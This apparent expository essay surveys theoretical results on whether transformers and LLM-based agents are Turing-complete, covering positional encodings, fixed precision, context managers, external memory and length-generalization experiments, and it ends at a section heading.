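*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, as long as its context window is long enough to hold the machine's tape. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao et al., September 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete. The two theorems are compatible because Li and Wang adjust the positional encoding to the length of the window, while Qiao et al. use the same encoding for inputs of every length.

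### A queue instead of a tape

A Post machine is a finite automaton with a queue. It removes symbols from the front of the queue and adds symbols at the back. Post machines are as powerful as Turing machines, because a queue can store a tape as a loop, with the cell under the head at the front. When the Turing machine moves right, the Post machine removes the front symbol and adds the newly written symbol at the back, which brings the next cell to the front. When the Turing machine moves left, the Post machine has to move almost every symbol in the queue from the front to the back. With a tape of $s$ cells, one step of the Turing machine can take about $s$ steps of the Post machine.

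Li and Wang pad the queue with blanks to a fixed length $s$ and let it lose one symbol and gain one at every step. A context window of $s$ tokens behaves the same way, since each new token pushes the oldest one out. In their construction, every token contains a symbol and the state of the machine. The transformer needs only the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest to write the next token.

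A small Post machine that counts up in binary shows how this works. The number starts with its lowest digit, and a # follows the highest digit.

| State | Front symbol | Symbol added at the back | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | copy |
| copy | 0 or 1 | the same symbol | copy |
| copy | # | # | carry |
| carry | # | # | halt |

On the input 011, which is six, a transformer with a window of four tokens writes the following:

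| Symbols in the window, oldest first | State in the newest token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 # | carry | 1, copy |
| 1 1 # 1 | copy | 1, copy |
| 1 # 1 1 | copy | 1, copy |
| # 1 1 1 | copy | #, carry |
| 1 1 1 # | carry | 0, carry |
| 1 1 # 0 | carry | 0, carry |
| 1 # 0 0 | carry | 0, carry |
| # 0 0 0 | carry | #, halt |

After four tokens the window contains 111, which is seven in binary. The next increase needs a fourth digit, so the machine stops. If it started at 000, it would write 32 tokens before stopping, still with a window of four tokens. With 20 digits, it would need a window of 21 tokens and would write about 22 million tokens.

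### One layer and one attention head

The transformer that does this has one layer and one attention head. Its positional encoding depends only on how far back a token is. In a window of four, the oldest token gets a 2, the newest gets a 1, and the two between get a 0. The attention head uses these numbers as its scores, so hard attention selects the oldest token and copies its symbol into the vector of the newest, which already contains the state. The feed-forward network then looks up the rule for that state and symbol.

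The transformer also writes the first # itself. After the three input symbols, no token is three places back, so the highest score is the current token's own score of 1. The head copies this score along with the symbol and adds it to the 1 already there. If the total is 2, the window is not yet full and the network writes a blank. If the total is 3, the network applies a rule.

For $c$ bits of state, each vector has $c + 8$ numbers (ten in this example), and the attention step uses no number larger than 3. To simulate a machine with a million tape cells, one moves the 2 from the token three places back to the token 999,999 places back and keeps all the learned weights the same.

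With these scores, softmax would give the oldest token in a window of 1,000 only 0.7% of the weight.

### What a window of a given length can compute

Li and Wang prove that transformers of constant size with a window of length $s(n)$, where $s(n)$ is at least the input length $n$, solve exactly the problems in SPACE($s(n)$). The construction above shows that they can solve every problem in this class. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer while storing only the last $s(n)$ tokens, because it can recompute a whole pass for each token, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's space bound.

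With windows of polynomial length, these transformers therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that Turing machines can solve with a polynomial amount of tape. PSPACE contains P, and complexity theorists widely believe that it is much larger. Some of its hardest problems are puzzles such as Sokoban, where a solver needs little memory to store the current position but may have to try a huge number of moves. Li and Wang's transformers can solve them because their chains of thought can be exponentially long.

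In most earlier constructions the window has to hold the whole history, so its length grows with the running time. Li and Wang cite Ryan Williams's 2025 proof that a Turing machine with several tapes running for $t$ steps can be simulated with only about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ cells. For a trillion steps that is roughly six million cells, up to a constant factor. The simulation saves memory by recomputing intermediate results, so it takes many more steps.

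The theorem holds only if a machine can compute the length of the window, a condition Li and Wang don't state. Suppose the window had $2n$ tokens if the $n$th computer program halts and $2n + 1$ if it doesn't. A transformer could then solve the halting problem by going round its window once and checking whether the number of tokens is even.

### Fewer tokens for each machine step

Simulating $t$ steps of a Turing machine on $s$ tape cells takes on the order of $t \cdot s$ tokens, so a million steps on a thousand cells could take about a billion tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduce the number of tokens per machine step from $s$ to $s^c$, where the positive exponent $c$ can be as small as one likes if the network has enough heads and layers.

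Li and Wang replace the single queue with many. They represent the tape as two stacks and spread each stack over several levels of queues, with each level longer than the one before by the same factor. The top of the stack is in the shortest queues, where each symbol soon returns to the front. When a level is full, half of its contents move to the next level, and when it is empty, it refills from there. If each level is ten times as long as the one before, a transfer one level further down takes ten times as long but happens about a tenth as often, so every level adds about the same average time.

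For a machine with $k$ tapes and a network whose number of heads times number of layers is $K$, each machine step takes on the order of $s^{6k/K}$ tokens, where $s$ is the number of tape cells. With two tapes and a million cells, a step takes about a million tokens when $K = 12$, which gives one level, and about ten when $K = 72$, which gives six levels, both up to a constant factor. Li and Wang calculate that with $K = 6{,}000$, a realistic number for a large language model, each level needs to be only twice as long as the one before for any tape of up to $2^{500}$ cells.

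Each head in this construction attends to one token at a fixed distance, so producing a token takes the same amount of work regardless of window length, whereas ordinary attention compares each new token with all the others.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, move part of the computation out of the chain of thought. Their transformer runs the same block of layers $L$ times before it writes a token, and each run performs one step of the queues. This shortens both the window and the chain of thought by a factor of $L$. With ten runs per token, a tape of a million cells needs a window of about 100,000 positions. Total memory stays the same, because the network stores the results of every run separately for each position. Zhou and Lu assume that the stored values for the input are already in place at the start, and they don't count the work of producing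 them.

### Why a fixed positional encoding runs out

Qiao and colleagues study a more ordinary transformer, with softmax and rotary encodings. It can attend to the whole text and write a chain of thought of any length. Every number has $q$ decimal places, and any number above $10^q$ counts as infinite.

Rotary encodings multiply the distance between two tokens by fixed frequencies to get angles, which repeat after a full turn. With numbers kept to two decimal places, a full turn is 6.28 and every frequency is a multiple of 0.01, so every angle makes a whole number of turns in 628 positions. A token 5 places back then has the same positional encoding as a token 633 places back. With six decimal places, the encoding repeats after at most about 6.3 million positions.

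The proof compares what an attention head computes on the sum 0+1+1+…+1, with a very large number of copies of "+1", and on the same sum with 628 more copies. If the additional tokens have low scores, their exponentials round to zero and they contribute nothing. Otherwise, the shorter text already contains more than 10,000 tokens with the same vectors and positional encodings. Each has an exponential of at least 0.01, so the sum in the denominator of softmax exceeds 100 and counts as infinite. Every weight is then a number divided by infinity, which is zero, so the head contributes nothing with or without the extra copies.

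The additional copies therefore leave the result of the first layer unchanged, and the same argument applies to each later layer, so the transformer chooses the same next token for both sums. This repeats for every later token. The transformer writes the same chain of thought and answer for both sums, although the correct answers differ by 628.

Qiao and colleagues state the theorem for functions that give a different answer for every number of repetitions, as this sum does. The same argument rules out recognizing $a^nb^n$, because adding 628 a's doesn't change the network's output.

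The proof guarantees an error only on very long inputs. It needs about 6.3 million copies per layer with two decimal places of precision, and about $6 \times 10^{18}$ with six. Real networks may make errors on much shorter inputs for other reasons.

### Sums that stop growing

The rule that large numbers become infinite isn't realistic, because a 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. In floating-point arithmetic, long sums usually stop growing well before they would overflow. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) use this in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* to prove limits on transformers that round as real hardware does.

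An 8-bit format called E5M2 keeps three significant bits. Adding 1.25 repeatedly in this format gives

$$1.25,\ 2.5,\ 4,\ 5,\ 6,\ 7,\ 8,\ 10,\ 12,\ 14,\ 16,\ 16,\ 16,\ \ldots$$

The next value after 16 is 20, so 17.25 rounds to 16 and the sum stops growing. An attention head that counts this way can count no higher than eleven.

Park and colleagues study whether transformers without positional encodings can represent every function for which reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. In a number format with $p + 1$ significant bits, these transformers can represent all such functions on inputs of up to $6 \cdot 2^p - 2$ tokens, but not on inputs of $9 \cdot 2^p$ or more tokens, regardless of the number and size of their layers.

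| Format | $p$ | All such functions up to | Not all from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, E5M2 | 2 | 22 tokens | 36 tokens |
| 8-bit, E4M3 | 3 | 46 | 72 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 766 | 1,152 |
| 16-bit | 10 | 6,142 | 9,216 |
| 32-bit | 23 | about 50 million | about 75 million |

In E5M2, for example, no transformer of this kind can tell twelve a's followed by 24 b's from eleven a's followed by 25 b's. The positive result's limit is 22 rather than 11 because the network can compute one stalled count from the input length and the other counts. But the positive result allows a separate network for each input length.

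Rounding can also make these transformers more powerful. In exact arithmetic, a transformer without positional encodings that attends to its whole input can't detect the order of its tokens. In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, and Park and colleagues show how a network can use this to recover the order of its tokens if they are all different, except for which of the first two came first. Adding a positional encoding to the tokens, however, always destroys some information, since adding 1 to 0 and adding 1 to a tiny number can both give 1.

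If each head adds its terms from left to right, as Park and colleagues assume, a transformer with fixed precision is a finite automaton and recognises only regular languages. For a given query, the running total has a fixed number of bits, and each token changes it by an amount that depends only on the token's vector and its place in the repeating positional encoding. There are finitely many possible queries and highest scores, so a finite automaton can keep a running total for every combination, and it can do this for each layer. Chain of thought doesn't help, because the network loses the ability to find a particular place in the text as the text gets longer, and the automaton's state at the end of the input determines everything the network writes afterwards.

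### Dilution at unlimited precision

With unlimited precision, the positional encodings need not repeat, and rounding doesn't stop sums from growing. But Qiao and colleagues prove that one token's influence in a fixed softmax transformer still shrinks as the text gets longer.

With fixed weights and rotary encodings, every attention score lies between some $-S$ and $S$. One token among $n$ can therefore get a weight of at most $e^{2S}/n$. If somebody changes one token early in the text, the first layer changes the last position's vector by at most about $1/n$. It also changes the vector at every position $j$ in between by about $1/j$. The second layer averages over these, and since $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ is about $\ln n$, the change at the last position can grow to about $(\ln n)/n$. Each further layer can add another factor of $\ln n$. For a model with $L$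 layers, the output changes by at most

$$C \cdot \frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on the text.

Qiao and colleagues show that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. They use a network that gives every position equal weight and adds the average to the existing vector. In a text of 1,000 tokens, changing the first token's vector by one unit changes the last token's vector by 0.001 after one layer and by 0.0095 after two.

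The bound is not very informative for texts of realistic length. A head whose scores range from −10 to 10 can put 99.8% of its weight on one token out of a million. For a model with twelve layers, $(\ln n)^{11}/n$ stays below 1 only once the text has about $5 \times 10^{17}$ tokens.

For arbitrarily long texts, however, Qiao and colleagues conclude from the bound that no fixed transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length if the best token must always win by a fixed margin. For example, (((0+0)+0)+1) is 1 and (((0+0)+0)\*1) is 0, although they differ in only one symbol, and both can be made longer by adding the same number of zeros. At some point the model has to write different tokens for the two expressions. Until then it has written the same text after both, so if the expressions are long enough, its scores for the next token are almost equal in the two cases. It therefore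 can't prefer one token by a fixed margin in the first case and another token by the same margin in the second.

A chain of thought doesn't get around this, because the model must already produce different tokens for the two expressions to copy the decisive symbol into the text. But a model that always picks the highest-scoring token needs no margin, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The margin matters if the model samples its tokens, since two tokens with almost equal scores are then almost equally likely.

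Rounding to a fixed number of digits can prevent dilution. Suppose one token scores 15 points higher than all the others. The exponential of each other token's score is about 0.0000003 times that of the highest. With exact arithmetic, a billion such tokens together leave the best one with 0.3% of the weight. With six decimal places, each of these ratios rounds to zero, and the best token gets a weight of exactly 1 however many others there are. Qiao and colleagues use this effect to construct Turing-complete agents that combine fixed-precision transformers with an external memory. They note that their results on dilution don't carry over to fixed precision.

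Zhou and Lu also obtain exact attention from a softmax with finite precision, so their version of Li and Wang's construction doesn't need hard attention. In Brösamle and Eckstein's softmax networks, however, the exponents have to get longer as the context grows, and those of the attention weights lengthen fastest.

### A probability of zero

Qiao and colleagues also prove a theorem about trained models that pick the highest-scoring token. According to their summary, a randomly trained transformer with unlimited precision is not Turing-complete with probability one "under reasonable conditions".

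The proof uses the output biases, which are constants that the model adds to the final score of each possible token. When two long inputs differ in one symbol and have different answers, the model has to write some token a after one input and a different token b after the other at the first point where the correct texts differ. Its scores are nearly the same in both cases, so it can do this only if the difference between the biases for a and b lies in a very narrow range. As the inputs get longer, this range shrinks towards a single value. If training produces weights that vary continuously, the probability that the difference equals that value is zero.

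This assumes that each input has only one correct text. If a model may write any of $f(n)$ different chains of thought for an input of length $n$, there are up to $f(n)^2$ pairs of texts, each with its own narrow range. The combined size of these ranges still shrinks to zero if $f(n)$ grows more slowly than about $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore requires the permitted chains of thought to be fixed in advance, with fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ of them for each input.

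Qiao and colleagues consider this reasonable, since there may be only a few ways to solve a problem. It fits a model that has to calculate in a prescribed format. For example, they prove that the probability is zero if the model must always evaluate the leftmost innermost operation and write the result in a fixed form. But free-form reasoning allows far more variation. If a model can add or leave out a filler word at each of 20 places, it has more than a million possible texts, while $\sqrt{n}$ for an input of a million tokens is 1,000.

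The theorem shows that a trained model almost never gives correct answers at every length while also keeping to a short list of texts chosen beforehand. The list has to be the same for all the models that training could produce. Always picking the highest-scoring token isn't enough to satisfy this condition, because each model then writes only one chain of thought for each input, but different models may write different ones. The theorem is therefore much weaker than the claim that trained models are almost never Turing-complete.

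The assumption about continuous weights also fails on real computers, which store each weight in a fixed number of bits. There are then only finitely many possible models, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if even one of them works. They leave open whether a fixed transformer with unlimited precision can be Turing-complete when none of these conditions apply.

### What each result holds fixed

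The table lists the main results on transformers whose weights are the same for every input length. It also includes Jiang and colleagues' softmax construction for comparison.

| Result | Context window | Positional encoding | Attention | Precision | Turing-complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wang | as long as the tape | adjusted to the window | hard | fixed | yes |
| Zhou and Lu | shorter than the tape by the number of runs per token | adjusted to the window | hard, or softmax with rounding | fixed | yes |
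| Pérez and colleagues | whole text | the same for all lengths | hard or softmax | fixed | no |
| Qiao and colleagues | whole text | rotary, the same for all lengths | softmax with rounding | fixed | no |
| Qiao and colleagues | whole text | rotary, the same for all lengths | exact softmax | unlimited | not with a fixed margin, otherwise open |
| Jiang and colleagues | whole text | binary, the same for all lengths | softmax with scores multiplied by $\log n$ | grows with the text | yes |

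Li and Wang's answer differs from that of Qiao and colleagues because of the positional encoding. Li and Wang's attention head has to find the token exactly $s - 1$ places back. With a rotary encoding of two decimal places, this works for windows of up to 628 tokens. In a longer window some tokens share an encoding, so the head can't tell which one is right. Li and Wang avoid this problem with an encoding that marks a single distance, which they change whenever the window changes.

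The dilution bound doesn't apply to Jiang and colleagues' network because it assumes that attention scores are bounded and that small changes in a layer's input cause only small changes in its output. The network's scaled scores and threshold units violate both assumptions.

Pérez and colleagues had already ruled out Turing-completeness for their type of transformer at fixed precision, where distant positions eventually share an encoding. Their first paper, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, also addressed a similar apparent contradiction. Other researchers had argued that the original transformer needed additional features to learn general procedures. Pérez and colleagues replied that this was consistent with their proof of Turing-completeness, since those researchers assumed fixed precision and the proof did not.

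Li and Wang count only the number and precision of the learned weights as the size of the model, and treat the positional encoding as part of the architecture. The encoding contains little information, since specifying a window of a million tokens takes only about 20 bits. But someone has to choose the window length before the computation starts, and no algorithm can choose a sufficient length for every program and input. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because halting is decidable for machines with a known amount of memory.

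Pérez and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2019 about the Neural GPU, a network whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. Adding blank symbols to the input gives it more memory, but they considered this only a partial solution, because nobody can know in advance how much memory a problem will need. Li and Wang list as an open question how a positional encoding could adapt during the computation. Without such an encoding, the computation has to restart with a longer window whenever the tape runs out, and Cui and colleagues dispute that a model with a longer window is still the same model.

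## What can a deployed language model with a fixed context window compute?

A deployed language model has fixed weights, a fixed number format and a fixed context window length. When a text outgrows the window, a program around the model has to decide which tokens go into the window next. Cui and colleagues therefore treat a deployed model as a system with three parts: the transformer, the rule that picks the next token from its scores, and a context manager. The manager stores the text, fills the window with at most $N$ tokens and updates the stored text after each new token. All three parts stay the same for every input, and only the stored text can grow.

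Cui and colleagues argue that most published claims of Turing-completeness concern a scaling family, a series of models whose window or precision grows with the input or the computation. The window grows in every scaling-family result they list, and the precision stays constant in only two. One of these is Li and Wang's construction, whose window has to hold the simulated tape. Cui and colleagues compare such results to a 1972 theorem by John Savage. If a Turing machine solves a problem in $T(n)$ steps, then for every input length $n$ there is a circuit with on the order of $T(n)^2$ gates that solves it for inputs of that length. Each circuit handles only one input length, so the theorem doesn't show that any single circuit is universal. Similarly, a series of ever larger transformers shows how many resources a computation needs, but not that any one transformer can carry it out for all inputs.

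### Is a transformer with a longer window a new model?

Li and Wang can reasonably reply that their transformers all share the same weights and differ in only one number in the positional encoding, whereas circuits for different input lengths can be completely unrelated. A longer window then looks like more tape for the same machine.

Cui and colleagues trace their argument to Hessam Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, first published in April 2023 and revised in October 2024. He reviewed sixteen papers and judged that five wrongly claim Turing-completeness for their models, while eight achieve it with models that differ from transformers in critical ways. His revised post supports Li and Wang on the context window, however, because it no longer treats a maximum window as part of the model. A transformer may work badly on texts longer than those it was trained on,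 but he regards that as a separate question about training.

The two positions come closer if one adds a rule for what happens when the window fills up. Suppose the window starts at 1,000 tokens, and whenever the tape fills it, the system doubles the window, adjusts the positional encoding and restarts from the input. Since the worst-case time per machine step is proportional to the window, the abandoned runs at most about double the total time. This single finite procedure handles inputs of every length, so it is Turing-complete. But it changes the transformer's positional encoding, which Cui and colleagues' definition of a fixed system doesn't allow. Their definition better describes a product whose users can't lengthen the window when a computation needs more space.

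### Counting the windows

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can fill a million-token window in $(10^5)^{10^6} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ ways. Suppose the context manager drops the oldest token whenever it adds a new one, and the model always picks its next token by the same deterministic rule. Each window then determines the next, so the system is a finite automaton. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that this is true of any model with a bounded context. The system therefore can't be Turing-complete, and after at most $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ tokens it must either have stopped or be in a loop.

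That limit on running time has no practical effect. A model that had written a thousand tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced about $4 \times 10^{20}$ tokens. Counting isn't a problem either, since ten digits are enough to count to a billion.

The limit on memory is much easier to reach. A full window holds about 16.6 million bits, or two megabytes. Suppose the system reads a three-megabyte file, then a second one, and has to say whether they are identical. There are $2^{24{,}000{,}000}$ possible first files, far more than the possible contents of the window, so some different files must leave the same contents in the window, and the system can't tell them apart. This holds however the manager compresses the old text, as long as it keeps nothing outside the window. If rare errors are acceptable, the system could compare short checksums instead.

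Simply dropping the oldest tokens wastes some of the memory that the window provides. If a model with a million-token window receives a prompt of 1,000,001 bits, with one token per bit, it loses the first bit before it writes anything, so it can't determine whether the number of 1s is even.

### Summaries

Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have commands that replace part of a long conversation with a summary. In Cui and colleagues' version, once the stored text has at least $N - 1$ tokens, the manager gives the transformer a summary instruction followed by the first $N - 1$ tokens, then replaces those tokens with the summary. For simplicity, they assume the summary is a single token.

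With a window of four tokens, such a system can check whether 101101 has an even number of 1s:

| Stored text | Tokens to summarise | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | even |
| even 1 0 1 | even 1 0 | odd |
| odd 1 | none, because the text now fits | even, the answer |

A summarising system can process inputs of any length, but Cui and colleagues prove that it can recognise only regular languages. A Turing machine that reads the input once from left to right can simulate the system. The machine needs to store only the latest summary, the tokens that have entered the window since that summary, and workspace for one pass through the transformer. All of this fits into a constant number of cells, and Turing machines with constant space recognise exactly the regular languages.

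A summary can also record the current state of any finite automaton, so every regular language has a summarising system that recognises it. But no such system can check whether two strings are equal, or whether the sum of two binary numbers is correct, for inputs of every length. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction can do more with summaries only because its model grows with the tape.

### A queue of tokens

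A manager can also store the whole text as a queue. The window covers the first $N$ tokens, the model's next token goes to the back, and the manager deletes the token at the front. The window can have the same length for every input because it covers only the front of the queue, whereas in Li and Wang's construction it has to hold the entire queue. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found that a window of two symbols is enough for such a system to simulate a Turing machine.

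The model has no memory between steps, so the queue has to hold everything the computation needs. Each symbol stands for one tape cell, and the symbol under the head also records the machine's state. To move the head, the model passes this extra mark, written here as a star, to a neighbouring cell. If the second symbol in the window has a star, the model writes the first symbol back with a star. If the first symbol has the star, the model writes it back without one. It copies all other symbols unchanged.

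| Queue, front first | Window | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| a b c* d | a b | a |
| b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| d a b* c | | |

After three steps the star has moved left from c to b. Moving it right is harder, because the window shows the front symbol and its right neighbour but not its left one. When d is at the front, the window contains d and a, so it doesn't show that c has the star. The star therefore has to travel left around the loop to reach d.

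Schuurmans and colleagues use three markers to stop it in the right place. One stays on c, the second circles the queue, and the third advances by one cell each time the second completes a circle. When the third reaches d, it waits for a signal from c. In the full construction, with a queue of $n$ symbols, a move to the left takes $2n$ steps and a move to the right takes $n(n-1)^2 + 3n$. For 1,000 symbols, that is 2,000 steps to move left and about a billion to move right.

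If the model writes one token per step, the queue never gets longer than the input, so a Turing machine can copy the queue onto its tape and simulate the system in linear space. Conversely, Cui and colleagues construct a transformer with one layer and two attention heads that can apply any rule turning two symbols into one. Fixed systems with this manager therefore solve exactly the problems in SPACE($n$). For example, they can recognise marked palindromes and test whether a logical formula is satisfiable by trying every assignment, though the satisfiability test may take exponentially many steps.

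Simulating every Turing machine requires a queue that can grow, so the model must sometimes write two tokens before the window moves. In Schuurmans and colleagues' construction, this happens only when the head reaches the # that marks the end of the tape. The model then replaces that # with a blank cell and a new #. An existing language model can do this by writing until it produces a stop token, which the manager discards.

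### Checking a real model rule by rule

The small window makes it possible to check an existing model exhaustively. Schuurmans and colleagues converted a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules for the queue. They put all the rules into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, set the model to always pick the highest-scoring token, and tested each rule. The model applied all 2,027 correctly. Each step depends only on the two symbols in the window, so these tests cover computations of any length.

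The proof requires the model to give the same answers every time. A single wrong symbol can corrupt the computation, and the simulation takes very many steps. If the model made one mistake in a million calls, simulating a single move to the right on a queue of 1,000 symbols would produce about a thousand mistakes. The manager also works differently from an ordinary chat program. Language models learn to predict the token directly after the window, but here the manager puts the new token at the far end of a queue that may be much longer than the window.

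### Outside memory and agents

Schuurmans (2023) gave the model an external memory instead of a queue. The memory is a dictionary that stores strings under names, and one of its entries holds the next prompt. A short program fetches this prompt, replaces its references to memory entries with their values, and sends it to the model. The program then finds any assignments in the reply, applies them to the memory, and repeats.

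Schuurmans used this loop to run the same 15-state machine on Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In state A, the machine moves right whatever it reads. If it reads a 0, it writes a 0 and changes to state B. If it reads a 1, it writes a 1 and stays in A. The prompt for state A gives a series of worked examples, then the first outcome as the default and the second as an exception for the symbol 1. The model only has to repeat the outcome that applies, and the program updates the tape cell, the head's position and the next prompt.

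The model receives one tape symbol at a time and never the head's position, which can be an arbitrarily long number, so the prompts stay short however long the tape is. State F behaves the same for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts to check, and the model answered all of them correctly. Schuurmans describes this behaviour as brittle. Some other language models failed, and he couldn't get reliable results for instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

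*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* proves a more general theorem about agents, programs that call a language model in a loop. For every Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent that simulates it, using at most one more round than the machine takes steps. A decision transformer reads the memory and determines whether the computation has finished. If it hasn't, an execution transformer works out the machine's next step. Simple tools carry text between the parts and write the result into the memory. The agent's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the number of machine states but doesn't depend on the input, so the same agent handles inputs of every length.

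The theorem doesn't fully describe a deployed agent, because the decision transformer receives the entire memory as input, and the memory may grow with the number of steps. Qiao and colleagues therefore fix the precision but not the context window. Schuurmans's loop needs only a fixed window, because his prompts have bounded length.

Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one request, with as much written reasoning as fit in its reply. In the agent, the model chose the next operator and calculated its result, while tools fetched the two numbers and wrote the result back into the expression.

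| Model | Agent's lead in accuracy at 30 operators |
|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 23 percentage points |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| GLM4.5-air | 35 |

On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better than the models alone, or did worse, because an error in any round makes the answer wrong. Over all expressions, GLM4.5-air got 72.9% right alone and 83.4% as an agent. The agent made fewer mathematical errors (126 against 341), but it more often broke the required format or ran out of tokens (90 against 11). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, since the agent also gets many more calls to the model.

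The following table summarises how the manager changes what a transformer with fixed weights, precision and window can compute:

| What the manager does | What it stores outside the window | What the system can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the latest $N$ tokens | nothing | problems whose answer depends on the last $N$ tokens |
| Summarises old text | input not yet read | exactly the regular languages |
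| Runs a queue, one token per step | a queue as long as the input | exactly SPACE($n$) |
| Runs a queue, up to two tokens per step | a growing queue | everything computable |
| Reads and writes a dictionary | a growing dictionary | everything computable |

### Does the manager do the computing?

In the last two rows, the unbounded memory comes entirely from the manager, and a powerful enough manager could do all the computing too. Cui and colleagues point out that if the manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of the transformer.

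Schuurmans tried to prevent this by restricting his program to operations that a finite automaton can perform, such as matching patterns and adding 1 to a number. But a step of a Turing machine changes only a few neighbouring symbols, so a finite automaton that repeatedly rewrites a growing text can simulate any Turing machine. Qiao and colleagues require their tools to run in linear time and to be the same for every Turing machine. Linear time is also enough for a tool to carry out one step of a universal machine. In their construction the execution transformer applies the machine's rules, but the restrictions on the tools alone don't guarantee this.

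A better test is to replace the transformer with something trivial and see what the rest of the system can still compute. The queue manager of Cui and colleagues passes this test, because it can only remove tokens from the front, shift the window, append what the transformer writes and remember a constant amount of information. If the transformer's replacement always copies the first token in its window, the queue rotates forever and computes nothing. The manager would fail the test if it could choose which tokens to append, because its constant-size memory and the queue would then form a Post machine, which is Turing-complete without any transformer.

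Schuurmans's loop does worse on this test. His program can insert the symbol under the head into the name of a memory entry. With different prompts, the program could therefore fetch an entry called A0 or A1 directly, selecting the right instruction even if the model only copied its prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues later acknowledged that the parsers do part of the computation, and they switched to the queue for that reason.

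Even with the queue, the model itself has to compute little. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each word from the three before it, would be enough. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used language models with random, untrained weights. They reduced the queue system to 1,857 rules and trained a pair of small networks to translate its symbols into inputs for the untrained model and back. Each symbol has its own fixed translation, so the random network has to combine the symbols when a rule depends on two of them. Above a certain size, both attention-based and recurrent networks applied every rule correctly.

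The theorems are still meaningful, because the control unit of a Turing machine is also a finite table that needs a tape to be universal. But a random language model can be universal in this sense as well as a good one. Lewandowski and colleagues accept this and conclude that training makes a model easier to program, not more powerful. They found a prompt in ordinary language that makes a trained Llama 4 model apply all 1,857 rules.

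They also conclude, too strongly, that language models fail at reasoning tasks because of poor prompting and not because of limits on what the models can compute. Their theorem applies to a model that runs inside a queue manager, makes no mistakes and may write as many tokens as it needs. A model that answers in one reply, with a fixed window and a token cap, can fail because the task needs more memory or steps than the model has.

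## Do trained models learn to carry out long computations?

The theorems described so far mostly settle what networks can compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. For example, a transformer with enough precision can check in a single pass whether a string has an even number of 1s. A trained network that gets every string right at the lengths it trained on may still fail on longer strings. To find out what networks learn, researchers usually train them on short inputs and test them on longer ones, where memorised answers don't help.

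### Fifteen tasks, tested on longer strings

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on fifteen tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the machine needed to recognize them, from finite automata, through stack machines and machines with a tape as long as the input, to Turing machines. The tasks came from every level except that of Turing machines.

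The networks trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and were then tested on strings of 41 to 500. Two of the recurrent networks also had a stack or tape that they learned to operate. The transformer could attend to the whole input but had to answer in a single pass, without intermediate steps. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols on the longer strings in the best run. Guessing would give 50% on every task in the table except sorting, where it would give 20%.

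| Task | Simplest machine | Recurrent | LSTM | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | finite automaton | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | stack machine | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | bounded tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | bounded tape | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
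| Multiply binary numbers | bounded tape | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols | bounded tape | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

A network counted as solving a task if it scored at least 90%. The plain recurrent network solved four tasks, all regular. The LSTM also solved sorting, which only requires counting. The network with a stack solved seven tasks, and the one with a tape solved eleven. None of them solved multiplication, probably because the usual method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length, while these networks run for only a constant number of steps per symbol.

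Delétang and colleagues also examined some of the trained networks. The network with a stack had learned the standard procedure for reversing a string: it pushed symbols onto the stack until the input ended and then popped them. This worked on strings twelve times longer than any in training.

A string of 500 bits fits into sixteen 32-bit neurons, so lack of memory doesn't explain why the plain recurrent network failed to reverse strings. Checking for an even number of 1s, reversing strings and adding binary numbers are all in TC0, so the transformer's failures don't follow from the theory of single passes either. More data and longer training didn't help, although the networks had enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly.

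The transformer succeeded on only two of the fifteen tasks, even though the researchers tried five options for its positional encoding and reported the best result. They suspect that the encodings caused the failures, because longer strings produce new encoding values. On the string-reversal task, the transformer's first-layer activations looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

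### Which procedures carry over to longer inputs

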